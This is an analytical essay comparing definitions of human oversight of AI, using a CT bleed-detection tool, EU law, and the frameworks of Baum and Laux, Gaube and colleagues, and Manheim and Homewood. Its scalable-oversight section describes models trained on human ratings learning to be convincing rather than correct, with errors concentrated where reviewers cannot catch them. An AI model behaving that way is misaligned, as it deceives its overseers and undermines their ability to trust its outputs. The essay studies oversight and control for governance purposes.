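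The difference matters most when the radiologist is absent. Under sign-off, no report goes out, so a wrong result does no harm, but a patient with a bleed may wait too long. With a veto window, the report arrives on time even if it is wrong. Which arrangement is safer depends on whether errors or delays do more harm, and a hospital could reasonably prefer sign-off. The lemma has the awkward consequence that the hospital would then have chosen the safer arrangement and given up oversight.

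A doctor who only watches is on the loop as long as they could intervene. Whether they are also an overseer depends on their preparation and on whether they are consciously monitoring.

### One driver, several processes

A person's role can change from one decision to the next. Baum and Laux describe an autonomous car that needs the driver to confirm each lane change but chooses routes around traffic by itself. The driver is in the loop for lane changes and on the loop for routing, since the driver can override the car's route. The driver is also in the loop for the destination, which the car cannot set.

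Emergency braking happens too fast for anyone to correct it in the moment, so the driver is not on the loop in the usual sense. But if the driver can adjust how sensitive the brakes are or the distance at which they trigger, Baum and Laux count this as a correction made in advance. A driver who enters a destination also acts in advance, but is in the loop because the car has no default destination, whereas it does have a default braking distance.

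The answer also depends on how broadly we describe the process. If the process is changing lanes, the driver is a gate. If the process is getting to the destination, the driver who approves a lane change only alters the journey, because the car may well arrive without changing lanes. In the hospital, if the process is marking scans, the tool does this by default and a radiologist who can overrule a mark is on the loop. If the process is issuing signed reports, the same radiologist is in the loop. Baum and Laux acknowledge that their classification depends on how one describes the process, but they give no rule for choosing between descriptions, so a hospital could pick the one that suits it.

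### Correction during, after and before

Baum and Laux distinguish three times when a person on the loop can correct a process. The table applies them to the CT tool.

| Timing | Example | Phase in the hospital's own cycle | Can it change the current result? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synchronous | A senior radiologist watches results arrive and corrects one before anyone acts on it | Runtime | Yes |
| Asynchronous | The safety officer reviews last week's results and has the threshold lowered | Inspection, leading to a new round of design | No, only later results |
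| Anticipatory | The hospital bars the tool from scans taken after brain surgery and revises the rule as it gains experience | Design | No, it limits what the tool may do in future |

All three take place within the provider's runtime, which contains the hospital's whole cycle. "Oversight at runtime" therefore covers all three if it means the provider's runtime, but only the first if it means the hospital's. This is one way to make sense of the word "typically" in the Dagstuhl definition.

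Synchronous and asynchronous correction are both reactions to something the system has done. Baum and Laux consider anticipatory correction different in kind because the person decides which decisions the system may make at all. In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) argue that AI agents need anticipatory correction because reviewing each of their many small actions would defeat the purpose of using an agent.

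The ability to correct a system later can have very little effect on what it does. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* followed eight tutors who reviewed chat logs from an AI learning assistant that 159 students used in a statistics course, and classed their work as asynchronous oversight. The tutors gave feedback on at least five conversations a week. The lecturer wanted to check the quality of this feedback first, and used it to update the model only once in three months. The tutors were unsure whether their interventions mattered. Until that update, their feedback had no effect on what the assistant told students, so it is doubtful that they were on the loop.

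Anticipatory correction raises the opposite worry, that it might turn every designer into an overseer, since all design choices constrain what a system does later. Baum and Laux propose a test with three conditions, all of which a correction has to meet:

- The person acts within the provider's runtime, on a system that is already in service.
- The person has a specific deployment in mind, as opposed to the system's behaviour in general.
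- The person can inspect how the system behaves and revise the constraints accordingly.

A carmaker that chooses a braking distance before the car goes on sale fails the first condition. If it later sends the same new distance to every car it has sold, it meets the first condition but fails the second. A taxi company that sets the distance for its own city and adjusts it after reviewing near misses meets all three.

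It is less clear whether a taxi company is on the loop if it could revise the distance but never looks at the near misses. Baum and Laux refer in one place to choices that nobody can revisit, which suggests that being able to revise the distance is enough. Elsewhere they refer to an "ongoing relationship" with the running system, which suggests that it isn't. The stricter reading seems better, because otherwise anyone who had once changed a setting would be on the loop for as long as the setting stayed adjustable. But it brings anticipatory correction closer to asynchronous correction, because the company has to review past operation to set limits for the future.

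Someone who passes the test is a human on the loop, but to be an overseer they must also meet the third definition. Part of that definition is conscious monitoring, which is hard for someone who only sets limits.

### Article 22 of the GDPR and Article 14 of the AI Act

Baum and Laux use their distinction to compare two European laws. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Lawyers widely read this as requiring a human in the loop. On that reading, a bank whose software rejects loan applications could comply by having a clerk click to confirm each rejection.

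Article 14 of the AI Act, by contrast, requires that people can "effectively" oversee a high-risk system. Baum and Laux take this to mean a person on the loop who is prepared and able to intervene. They conclude that well-run oversight under Article 14 may protect people better than the human in the loop that Article 22 appears to require. A loan officer who examines a sample of automatic rejections and reverses the bad ones may help applicants more than a clerk who confirms every rejection.

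The contrast is fair as a comment on the wording of Article 22, which is how Baum and Laux present it, but courts can look beyond the wording. In a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision, even though a lender makes the final choice about the loan. In the taxonomy's terms, the Court described the process more narrowly, as producing the score, and a bank employee who only decides on the loan is not in that loop.

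Article 22 also provides for correction. According to the Irish Data Protection Commission's *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling*, an organisation may make fully automated decisions if the person has expressly consented, a contract makes it necessary, or the law authorises it. The organisation must then protect the person's rights, which may include a right to human intervention. An employee who reconsiders a rejection because the applicant complained is correcting a decision the software has already made, and so is on the loop.

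The word "effectively" does not guarantee that oversight under the AI Act will work any better. An article on Verfassungsblog (2025), a site for legal scholarship, argues that the human involvement required by both laws often risks providing only the appearance of oversight.

The GDPR may change. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced in October that member states had agreed their position on simplifying data protection rules. The reform originally proposed weakening Article 22, but *The Digital Omnibus*, a commentary by the digital rights network EDRi, reports that a draft compromise among member states left that proposal out.

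### A gate that the AI Act calls oversight

The AI Act contains a counterexample to the lemma. Article 14(5) covers remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it, although the law allows exceptions for policing, migration, border control and asylum. These two people are a gate, since the deployer cannot act on the match without them. Yet Recital 73, which explains the rule, calls it an "enhanced human oversight requirement" and adds that one of the two may be the person who operates the system.

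Defenders of the lemma could reply that the two people are on the loop if we describe the process more narrowly. The system produces a match by default, and the two people can reject it. They are in the loop only for what the deployer does next.

This reply covers too many people. It applies equally to the radiologist who has to sign every report, because the tool marks each scan by default and the radiologist can reject the mark. Almost anyone who checks an AI system's output before it takes effect is on the loop for that output, including the clerk who could reject a recommendation but never does. The lemma therefore excludes hardly anyone who reviews an AI's work under the narrow description, while under the broad one it excludes people whose work the EU's legislators call oversight. Baum and Laux can accept excluding these people because they do not claim to explain the Act's terms, but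 a hospital or police force that has to comply with the Act cannot adopt their terms without adjusting them.

### The radiologist who signs and oversees

Many hospitals will want the radiologist who signs the reports to catch the tool's errors as well. Baum and Laux do not object to this in principle. They say one person can hold two roles, so the radiologist is in the loop as the doctor who issues the report and on the loop as the overseer of the tool. Gaube and colleagues, who include Baum and Laux, also say that the people in their model of the oversight process stand for roles. A radiologist who overrides a wrong result and reports the pattern to others takes part in both the task and its oversight, so their paper can place the radiologist in either.

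Courts may adopt a similar arrangement. *Judges-in-the-loop* (2026) examines what would follow if judges who use high-risk decision support also had to oversee it under the AI Act. Baum and Laux cite a judge who consults a reoffending score as an example of a human in the loop. To call the same judge an overseer, they would have to identify a second role for the judge.

Working in the loop keeps a radiologist who is also the overseer engaged and familiar with the scans, but it can take away the distance needed to criticise the tool. A radiologist who relies on the tool to get through a long list has a reason not to question it. Baum and Laux also warn of automation bias, whose treatment in the Act is the subject of *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025). They cite research by Ben Green and Yiling Chen in which algorithmic risk scores changed people's decisions, in some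 cases making them worse or less fair, even though those people formally had the final say.

An overseer can also lose distance from a system without any change in their causal position. Baum and Laux call human and machine "complementary" if the person could in principle have reached the same judgement by independent means, and "hybrid" if the judgement depends on the machine's way of representing the case. Their example of a hybrid is a clinician who oversees an early-warning system in intensive care. The clinician is on the loop because the system raises alarms by itself, but over time has learned to assess danger in patients in the system's terms. This clinician can still override an alarm, but may miss the same dangers the system misses. Standing outside the decision process is therefore not enough for independent judgement. A radiologist in the loop who reads the scan before looking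 at the tool's marks may be more independent than the clinician.

Baum and Laux suggest two ways to reduce the conflict between the roles. A hospital can add independent layers of oversight, so that someone other than the frontline radiologist reviews patterns across many cases or checks compliance with the rules. It can also design the system to reveal disagreement by comparing the radiologist's judgement with an independent benchmark. For instance, software could have the radiologist record a finding before it shows the tool's mark, then point out any difference. They accept that neither measure removes the conflict.

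By their own account of timing, a senior radiologist's weekly review comes too late for the patient whose bleed the tool missed. That patient depends on the radiologist who signs the report. Alerting this radiologist to disagreements is more promising because it helps while there is still time to act, though a full independent reading of every scan would take up much of the time the tool was supposed to save.

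One objection to the definition is that it excludes what many people call oversight. The reply that one person can hold two roles partly answers this, because the hospital can still appoint its frontline radiologists as overseers, but the objection also concerns the work they do. A radiologist reads the scan once, notices that the tool has missed a bleed, corrects the report and signs it. It is hard to say which part of this the radiologist does as the doctor in the loop and which as the overseer. If the hospital replaced mandatory sign-off with a ten-minute veto window, the radiologist could read and correct scans exactly as before, yet under the broad description of the process the same work would become oversight.

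The distinction is more convincing as a guide to what evidence to look for. A complete set of signatures proves that the approval gate was in place and that a radiologist signed off every time. To find out whether anyone was overseeing the tool, an inspector would have to check how often the radiologist corrected it and whether the corrections were right.

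## The view that oversight spans a system's whole life

A radiologist who signs or corrects reports one patient at a time may not notice that the CT tool misses more bleeds in women than in men, or that it misses slightly more each month. Writers who extend oversight beyond runtime usually have harms like these in mind.

### Harms that no single output reveals

Unequal treatment of groups is the clearest case. *A Systematic Approach to Group Fairness in Automated Decision Making* (2021) explains that researchers measure group fairness by averaging some property of an algorithm's decisions over the members of each group and comparing the averages. For the CT tool, they might compare the share of real bleeds that it misses in each group. A doctor can't make that comparison from one missed bleed.

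*Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* reports that the rate at which a model wrongly labelled chest X-rays as showing "no finding" differed by around 20 per cent between women over 80 and women aged 18 to 40. The researchers could measure this gap because they had more than 25,000 cases in each group.

Some unfairness can be detected in a single case. The 2021 paper also describes counterfactual fairness, under which a decision is fair if the person would have received the same one as a member of another group. A reviewer can check this for one job applicant, though they may have to rerun the system with altered details.

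Drift is hard to see for a similar reason. Suppose one scan in ten shows a bleed, and the share of bleeds that the tool catches falls from 95 to 85 per cent. In 200 scans, a radiologist would on average come across three missed bleeds instead of one, and could easily put the difference down to chance. In 10,000 scans, the misses would rise from 50 to 150.

Software can detect such changes from the sequence of outputs. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, a feasibility study on chest X-rays, uses a cumulative sum chart, which keeps a running total of the differences between the AI tool's outputs and those expected for patients of the same age and sex. Random differences tend to cancel out, but a lasting shift adds up until the total crosses a preset limit, which signals that the tool is reporting a finding more or less often than expected. This is only indirect evidence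 of error, because the chart tracks how often the tool reports a finding, not whether it is right. If the hospital starts to admit sicker patients of the same age and sex, the total may cross the limit even though the tool works as well as before.

Aggregate checks matter even more if radiologists don't read every image. Hospitals normally audit quality by looking for discrepancies between readers, but *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* points out that they can't do this once software reports the normal X-rays by itself. The paper suggests that radiologists read a random selection of those X-rays so that the hospital can still audit the tool.

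Many hospitals don't do this kind of monitoring. AI tools for radiology commonly go unmonitored once they are in use, according to Fang, Johnston and colleagues (2025) in *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI*. In *State of the AI*, Cook, Klug and colleagues (2026) report that their team at the Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, has released 17 algorithms into practice since 2019 but only recently began to focus more on monitoring them. They found few practical reports from elsewhere. According to *Digital infrastructures and data interoperability in radiology for prevention*, a hospital that doesn't conduct regular audits may keep using a model whose performance has declined unnoticed.

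All this shows that someone should look at results in aggregate, but not that we should call this work oversight. A supporter of the runtime definition can agree that a hospital needs a safety officer to watch for drift but call that work quality assurance. The argument for the wider term is that the safety officer does the same things as the radiologist, only more slowly and on more data. Both observe the tool in use, look for signs of risk and act on what they find.

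### The framework of Gaube and colleagues

Gaube and colleagues build this idea into their definition. They define human oversight as a deliberate human activity that aims to sufficiently mitigate the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. One or more people monitor the system's operation and output, and intervene when professional judgement, established criteria or the law indicates that they should. Oversight is often distributed across several people, levels of management or even organisations.

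The framework separates what people oversee from the oversight itself. The task layer contains the task, the AI system, the people who work with it and the organisation around them. In the hospital, this includes the clinical protocols and the IT systems that carry the images. The oversight layer has its own task, people, technology and organisation, including the time the hospital allows for reviewing results. People are optional in the task layer, since a hospital could automate scan sorting almost completely. In the oversight layer, only the technology is optional.

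Overseers work in a loop of four steps, which Gaube and colleagues model on a control system that adjusts its actions in response to their effects:

1. Monitor: a radiologist compares the tool's result with the images and sees that it has missed a bleed.
2. Assess: the radiologist judges that the miss puts the patient at risk.
3. Decide: the radiologist chooses to override the result. Doing nothing is also an option at this step.
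4. Intervene: the radiologist changes the report that the tool generated.

The intervention changes the task layer, and the overseer then monitors the new situation. The same loop can run over weeks. For example, a safety officer sees a trend on a dashboard and considers its clinical impact. A committee then limits the tool to certain groups of patients, and the clinical lead suspends it for the others and reports the problem to the vendor.

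Monitoring and intervention can each fail in several ways. Monitoring succeeds only if the relevant information is available and overseers notice it and interpret it correctly. A drop in the tool's alert rate is no use to a safety officer whose dashboard doesn't show it, or who sees it and assumes there were fewer bleeds that month. For an intervention to succeed, the overseer has to be able to act, and a suitable action has to be feasible at the time. A clinical lead may have the authority to suspend the tool, but doing so may be impractical on a night when one doctor is covering the whole department.

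Gaube and colleagues also distinguish three increasingly demanding levels of effectiveness. Handover requires a person to take over when the system fails or reaches the limit of its competence. Error detection requires people to identify inadequate behaviour and decide whether to override it. Synergy requires people to correct the system when it is wrong and trust it when it is right, ideally so well that the two together do better than either would alone. Only synergy fully accounts for the harm overseers can do by overriding correct results.

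### Three layers in the hospital

The oversight layer may itself contain several layers. Gaube and colleagues argue for at least three, and an appendix to their paper applies them to head CT scans. The table summarises this example.

| Layer | Overseers | What they monitor | When | Possible interventions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Radiologists who write the reports | The tool's marks and scores for each patient, checked against the images and the patient's history | Continuously during clinical work | Ignore or override a result, ask for a second opinion, alert the neurosurgeons |
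| Systemic | Senior radiologists, safety and quality teams, system designers | Alert rates, clusters of overrides, incident reports, processing times | Every week or month, and after incidents or software updates | Recalibrate, retrain or redesign the tool; change protocols or staff training; restrict or suspend use |
| Compliance | Compliance officers, regulators, accreditation bodies | Audit findings, reports of harm, departures from the approved use | At periodic audits and after serious incidents | Require retraining or recertification; restrict or withdraw approval |

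Suppose the hospital buys a new scanner and the tool starts to miss small bleeds on that scanner's images. A radiologist notices one, corrects the report and files a discrepancy. This protects the patient, but the radiologist has no reason to suspect the scanner. At the end of the month, a senior radiologist sees that most of the overrides were on scans from the new machine. The hospital stops using the tool on those scans and asks the vendor to retrain it. A compliance officer then checks whether the tool's approval covered that type of scanner. If it did not, the hospital has been using the tool outside its approved purpose, and a regulator may step in even if no patient has been harmed.

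The layers depend on each other in this example, because the senior radiologist would have found nothing if the radiologists had corrected reports without recording their corrections. Software can support each layer. For the real-time layer, Fang and colleagues developed a monitoring system that rates how much confidence each result from a commercial haemorrhage detector deserves, without access to the detector's inner workings. They modelled it on asking several experts to review a case, and tested it on 2,919 scans.

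Adding layers also creates new ways to fail. The appendix's list of risks at the systemic layer includes diffusion of responsibility and the "normalisation of deviance", in which staff get used to a fault and stop treating it as one. When the researchers applied the framework to a hiring system, they found by writing down who did what that two designated overseers might each leave a problem to the other.

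The compliance layer is the least clearly defined. In the paper's main text, compliance overseers monitor the task "in real-time", but in the CT example they rely on periodic audits and incident reports. They differ from other overseers in the standard they apply. A compliance officer checks whether the hospital is using the tool as the law, the approval and the contract allow, while a senior radiologist judges whether it is good for patients. Counting regulators as overseers also makes the term very broad, since a national agency may never look at the hospital's scans unless someone reports an incident.

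### Whether retraining a system is oversight or engineering

The framework drops the seminar's reference to runtime. It also adds retraining and redesigning a system to what counts as intervention, alongside correcting an output or halting a process.

Both ideas had already come up at the seminar. Its working group on hiring had listed retraining and redesign, and according to Langer and colleagues, the group on human factors discussed overseers who do not work at runtime, such as auditors. The framework made both ideas part of its general account.

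The definition still does not quite cover a system's whole life. It concerns risks in the use of a system for a specific task, so the team that builds the first version of the CT tool has no task layer to monitor. Gaube and colleagues also say they focus mainly on real-time oversight. They mention that systems of several interacting AI models might also need guardrails built in before deployment.

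Counting retraining as an intervention could erase the distinction between oversight and engineering. Software companies routinely retrain and redesign their products. If this makes their engineers overseers, any company that regularly updates its products could claim to provide human oversight, and a hospital could name its vendor's engineers when an inspector asks who oversees its AI system. Sterz and colleagues avoided this problem in 2024 by excluding engineering decisions from their definition of oversight.

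The best reply is that retraining counts as an intervention only when someone has monitored the tool in use, recognised a risk and decided that retraining was the right response. The safety team that notices the drift and demands a new version is then overseeing the tool. The engineers who adjust the model are carrying out that decision, much as a nurse carries out a doctor's instruction to stop a drug. The CT appendix fits this reading, because it gives systemic overseers the authority to mandate updates or retraining. An engineer who speeds up the tool because a competitor's is faster is not overseeing it, since the change does not respond to a risk.

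This reply preserves the distinction but makes it harder to apply, because it now depends on the reasons for the work rather than the type of work, and reasons are often mixed. A single update may correct the drift and add a feature that the sales department wanted. One person may also hold both roles, as in the paper's own example of systemic oversight, a system designer who monitors drift and eventually retrains the system. An inspector would have to ask for records of who noticed the problem, what risk they saw and who decided on the remedy, since a vendor's release notes alone would be little evidence of oversight.

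Under this reply, the hospital also can't rely on the vendor alone. Gaube and colleagues want several layers because each catches problems that the others miss, so a well-run systemic layer doesn't make up for a missing real-time one. Their template for documenting oversight, however, lets users skip any layer that isn't relevant to their context or responsibility. A hospital that skipped the real-time layer would have to explain why no one needs to correct results before they reach patients.

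### Two other wide uses in Europe

The High-Level Expert Group on AI, which advised the European Commission, went further in its ethics guidelines of 2019. It described three modes of oversight, in wording that the web page *Human Agency and Oversight* reproduces:

- Human-in-the-loop: people can intervene in every decision cycle of the system. The group added that this is often "neither possible nor desirable".
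- Human-on-the-loop: people can intervene during the design cycle and monitor the system's operation.
- Human-in-command: people can oversee the system's overall activity, including its economic, social, legal and ethical effects, and decide when and how to use it.

The expert group defines the first two terms differently from Baum and Laux. For Baum and Laux, a person is in the loop if the process needs their contribution, whereas the expert group only required that the person be able to intervene. A radiologist who has ten minutes to veto each report would be on the loop for Baum and Laux but in the loop for the expert group. The group's definition of a human on the loop could also include a developer who changes the CT tool before any hospital has bought it. Baum and Laux would exclude this developer because the tool is not yet in service.

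Human-in-command includes the decision not to use an AI system in a particular situation. If a hospital board decides against using the CT tool for children, it removes the risk of the tool misreading a child's scan more completely than any overseer could. But this decision falls outside the runtime definition because it leaves no running system to monitor. The AI Act preserved a narrower version of this power in Article 14, which, as the European Commission reproduces it, requires that an overseer be able to decide "in any particular situation" not to use the system. This lets a radiologist set the tool aside for one patient, whereas the expert group's wording also covers the board that sets the policy.

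The European Data Protection Supervisor, which supervises how EU institutions handle personal data, takes a position between the wide and narrow views. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) defines oversight as the active involvement of at least one human operator who monitors the system's operations, evaluates its decisions and can intervene if necessary. The definition draws on Sterz and colleagues, but it applies to any automated decision-making system, including those that follow fixed rules and contain no AI.

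The EDPS recognises that oversight can occur at different stages, including before deployment, but focuses on real-time oversight. It considers this stage potentially the most consequential because an operator can still review the system's behaviour and step in before an output takes effect. Its definition also fits this stage best, since before deployment an operator has no live operations to monitor and no real decisions to evaluate, except in tests.

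One of the EDPS's examples suggests that reviewing results in aggregate can happen early enough to prevent harm. In 2020, the English exams regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to standardise school grades after comparing them with each school's past results. About 40 per cent of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted, and disadvantaged students suffered most. The EDPS cites the case because an external advisory group had no power to change how the regulator applied the algorithm. The harm also couldn't be detected from any single grade, since any one student might have deserved the lower mark. But the grades came as a batch, so someone with enough authority could have compared groups of students before the results went out. The CT tool, by contrast, produces its results one by one, so the first patients have gone home before there are enough scans to compare.

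### Scalable oversight

Researchers in AI alignment, who study how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, use "oversight" in another sense. Scalable oversight means supervising AI systems whose work people cannot easily judge, often to train them. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) quotes two definitions. Amodei and colleagues in 2016 defined the problem as how to use limited human oversight effectively when training a model. Bowman and colleagues in 2022 applied the term to supervising systems that "potentially outperform us on most skills relevant to the task".

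These are different difficulties. A developer who can afford to have a radiologist check only one training scan in a hundred is short of human attention. If the tool reports bleeds that no radiologist can see, more attention won't help, because radiologists can't check those reports. Bainbridge's control-room operators also lacked the ability to check the automation they monitored.

This difficulty matters in training because developers often reward a model for outputs that people rate highly. If the raters can't tell a correct answer from a convincing one, the model learns to be convincing. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue that the remaining errors will then be concentrated among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch. They define scalable oversight as improving the training signal on tasks that are hard for people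 to judge, for example by breaking a task into parts that are easier to judge.

*Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) compares three methods:

- In debate, AI systems argue for and against a claim, and a person judges the arguments. If one system claims that a long program is safe, the other can point to a single faulty line, and the judge has to check only that line.
- In recursive reward modelling, people delegate part of their judgement to AI evaluators. Other evaluators supervise these in turn, in a hierarchy that ultimately rests on human judgement.
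- With process reward models, the developer scores each step of the model's reasoning as well as its final answer. This works best in fields such as mathematics, where one can often verify a step by itself.

The evidence for debate is still mostly theoretical, and according to the paper, it is too early to rank the methods for AI agents that do open-ended work.

Bowkis and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute doubt that existing methods are enough to check whether a new AI model is safe, the task that concerns them most. Some of the smaller questions will still require judgement, and experts may disagree about them. The answers are also hard to combine. Suppose ten research papers each double the odds that a model is safe. Together they multiply the odds by 1,024 if they are independent, but may do little more than double them if all ten depend on the same untested assumption. Debate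 breaks a claim down into a deductive argument and offers no good way to combine uncertain answers that may all be wrong for the same reason.

Most of this work falls outside the runtime definition. A person who judges a debate during training is not monitoring a deployed system, and their verdict affects the model's later behavior, not an output that someone is about to use. The aim may also differ, since better training signals can make a model more capable as well as safer. The supervisor need not be human. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) describes the field as seeking reliable supervision of systems that may be more capable than a human "or otherwise weak" evaluator, and much research uses a weaker AI model in that role.

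The same paper's own method is an exception because it works at deployment. It combines techniques for making an AI agent avoid drastic actions with statistical methods that give formal guarantees, and applies them as the agent works through a series of steps. Debate could also be used at runtime. If a second AI system raised objections to the CT tool's result while the radiologist was reading the scan, the debate would be an enabler of the radiologist's oversight, much like the confidence ratings that Fang and colleagues developed.

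There is little sign of such uses so far. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* reports progress on scalable oversight protocols in limited scenarios, but no documented case of a leading AI company using them in production. It also reports no known literature on how to extend human oversight to very large volumes of AI output, such as the code and experiments AI systems produce when doing research.

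Wider definitions of human oversight differ on whether they include scalable oversight. Under the High-Level Expert Group's wording, people who judge debates during training are part of the human-on-the-loop mode because they intervene in the design cycle. Under the definition by Gaube and colleagues, their judging would count as human oversight only if the training responded to a risk that someone had found while monitoring the system in use.

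## The view that real-time intervention is control and oversight is governance

Suppose a senior radiologist watches the CT tool's results arrive and corrects one before anyone acts on it. This is a standard case of oversight under the Dagstuhl definition, but Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, would class most of it as control. They use "oversight" mainly for work at some distance from the system's operation, such as a review of last month's errors or supervision by a board.

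On this view, supervision includes both control and oversight. Control consists of operational measures that prevent failures, which people either build in beforehand or carry out while the system runs. Examples are a dose limit on a hospital drug pump and a shutdown procedure. Oversight takes place after the event, through policy and governance, or both. Its main uses are to detect failures, repair their effects and give people a reason to prevent the next one.

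### Company boards, control theory and weapons

The distinction between control and oversight comes partly from research on company boards. Manheim and Homewood draw on a 2017 study of investment funds by Cullen and Brennan, who found that some definitions used "control", "monitoring" and "oversight" interchangeably. Cullen and Brennan adopted an older definition of control as the capacity to "initiate, constrain, circumscribe, or terminate action", and defined oversight as watching others act without taking part. By these definitions, a fund manager who buys and sells shares has control, while directors who read the manager's reports provide oversight.

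Their other main source is control theory, the branch of engineering concerned with keeping a system within set limits. Engineers can control a system only if they know how it behaves and receive enough feedback about its state. A car's fuel injector works too fast for any person to supervise, but engineers can control it because they can specify in advance every situation that matters. If the setting changes or nothing limits what the system may do, they can't design adequate controls, so Manheim and Homewood doubt that anyone can yet control the most advanced AI systems reliably.

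They combine these ideas in a grid that other researchers developed for autonomous weapons. The grid crosses three periods (before, during and after deployment) with three layers (the technology, the people who work with it, and governance). Control covers four of the nine cells, those for the technology and the people who work with it before and during deployment. Oversight covers the other five. The senior radiologist who corrects a result as it arrives is working with the technology during deployment, so the correction counts as control.

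### Active and passive oversight

Manheim and Homewood divide oversight by how people take part and by what it achieves. In active oversight, people are involved throughout. In passive oversight, they step in only after an alert or after the event. Either kind can be preventative or remedial:

- Active and preventative: before a system's release, testers known as a red team try to make it fail, so that the developer can fix what they find.
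- Active and remedial: an inspector on a production line rejects defective products.
- Passive and preventative: software detects an anomaly and alerts a person who was not watching, and that person intervenes.
- Passive and remedial: a bank discovers a fraudulent payment and reverses it, or a person appeals to a human reviewer against an automated decision.

Some passive oversight neither prevents nor repairs the failure it reviews. Accident and near-miss reports, for example, come too late for the people involved, but they can keep a company from repeating its mistake and warn other companies. Managers may also be more careful if they expect failures to be exposed. Manheim and Homewood conclude that where the law relies on this kind of oversight, it should not let companies hide accidents or settle claims quietly, because secrecy removes most of the oversight's value.

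### Why a review is not enough

Manheim and Homewood hold that all preventative oversight depends on control, because detection alone doesn't reduce risk. This is the best reason to separate the two terms. A hospital might report that its CT tool is under human oversight because a committee reviews the tool's errors every month. That would be true in one ordinary sense of "oversight", but it would obscure the fact that nobody can stop a wrong result from reaching a patient. Late discovery may be good enough for a bank that can reverse a payment, but a hospital can't undo a brain injury. Manheim and Homewood warn that passive methods may satisfy a company's management duties and still fail to prevent a disaster.

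Supporters of the Dagstuhl definition can accept all of this and still apply the word "oversight" to real-time intervention rather than to the review. If oversight requires people to be able to intervene, the hospital can't call its committee's work oversight, because the committee has no power over the tool at runtime. The argument shows that we need two terms, but not that "oversight" should be the term for the review.

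### The inspector on the production line

Whether an activity counts as control or oversight can depend on where one draws the boundary of the system. Manheim and Homewood give the example of an automated production line where a person checks the products and rejects the bad ones. If the system is only the machinery, the inspector is outside it and provides active, remedial oversight. If the system also includes the inspector, the inspector is a human in the loop, and the inspection is one of the factory's controls.

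Suppose the line makes 1,000 products in a day, of which 20 are defective, and the inspector catches 18. On the first description, the system failed 20 times and an overseer corrected 18 of the failures. On the second, the system failed twice, because two of the 982 products it delivered were defective. The inspector's work is the same, but rejecting a product corrects a failure on the first description and prevents one on the second. Whether the inspector acts before or after a failure therefore depends on where the boundary is drawn.

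On the first description, the factory already has an overseer, but on the second it still needs someone to find out why two defective products got through, and whether the inspector was tired or had too little time. Manheim and Homewood let management choose between the descriptions, but insist that either way the factory document how it supervises the line.

Baum and Laux have the same difficulty with the radiologist who signs reports, whose role depends on whether the process is marking scans or issuing reports. Manheim and Homewood give some guidance on where to draw the line, arguing that if something outside a system controls its output, the two should be evaluated together. They apply this to language models that write out their reasoning before they answer. Such a model may produce unacceptable text in its reasoning and filter it out of the answer. If the underlying model is considered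 alone, the filter acts after the failure, but they treat the model and filter as one system and the filter as a control.

Under this guidance, the factory inspector would always be part of the system, and so would a radiologist who corrects the CT tool's results before they take effect. Most people close enough to correct an output in time would count as controls, so little active oversight would remain once a system is in use.

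### Where active oversight overlaps with control

Active oversight is hard to reconcile with the rest of the scheme. Manheim and Homewood define control as happening before or during operation, and oversight as happening afterwards or at the level of governance. Yet they write that active oversight involves people who monitor a system in real time and either intervene or fix the failures they find. A senior radiologist who watches results arrive and corrects them is doing active oversight, but not governance.

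Manheim and Homewood offer a partial solution when they say that active oversight can trigger human control. On this account, the radiologist oversees the tool while watching it and controls it when changing a report. This is consistent, and it matches the two halves of the Dagstuhl definition, monitoring and intervening. But timing then no longer separates oversight from control, since the same person does both within a minute. The solution also fits poorly with the research on boards, from which they conclude that control itself includes observation.

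Red-teaming causes a smaller problem because they class it as active, even though it takes place before deployment and so is not real-time monitoring of a system in use. They also acknowledge that some arrangements blur the distinction. With "variable autonomy", a person may make every important decision at one moment and only watch for trouble at the next.

The distinction between control and oversight is more useful for describing what an arrangement can do than for sorting people into controllers and overseers. An inspector can check whether someone would notice a failure, whether that person could stop it in time, and whether anyone would learn from it afterwards, and the answers are the same whichever of these abilities is called oversight.

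### Green's objection to human oversight policies

Ben Green also wanted to move the emphasis from the individual overseer to the institution, but for a different reason. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) defines human oversight narrowly, as human judgement at the moment an algorithm produces a particular prediction or decision. A typical example is a judge deciding whether to follow an algorithm's advice to release a defendant before trial. This definition is close to what Manheim and Homewood call control.

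Green collected 41 laws, bills, guidelines and other documents on the use of algorithms by governments and sorted them by main principle. Twenty restrict decisions made solely by automated means. Fourteen emphasise that officials keep their discretion, for instance to override a risk score. Seven require "meaningful" human involvement, but none defines it precisely.

Green finds two flaws in these policies. First, most of the research he reviews suggests that people can't reliably do what the policies ask of them. Second, the policies make bad algorithms look acceptable. He argues that if officials distrust an algorithm so much that they want people to override it often, they should improve it or stop using it.

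One of Green's examples is *State v. Loomis*, a 2016 case about COMPAS, a program that estimates how likely a defendant is to be arrested again. The Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider the score in sentencing as long as they used their own discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence, reasoning that the trial court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green replies that a score can improve sentencing only if it changes some sentences. His objection is slightly too strong, because a judge could let the score change the outcome of a close case without letting it decide every case. But the court gave judges little help in distinguishing these uses, and it relied on their discretion to make up for a tool whose accuracy it doubted.

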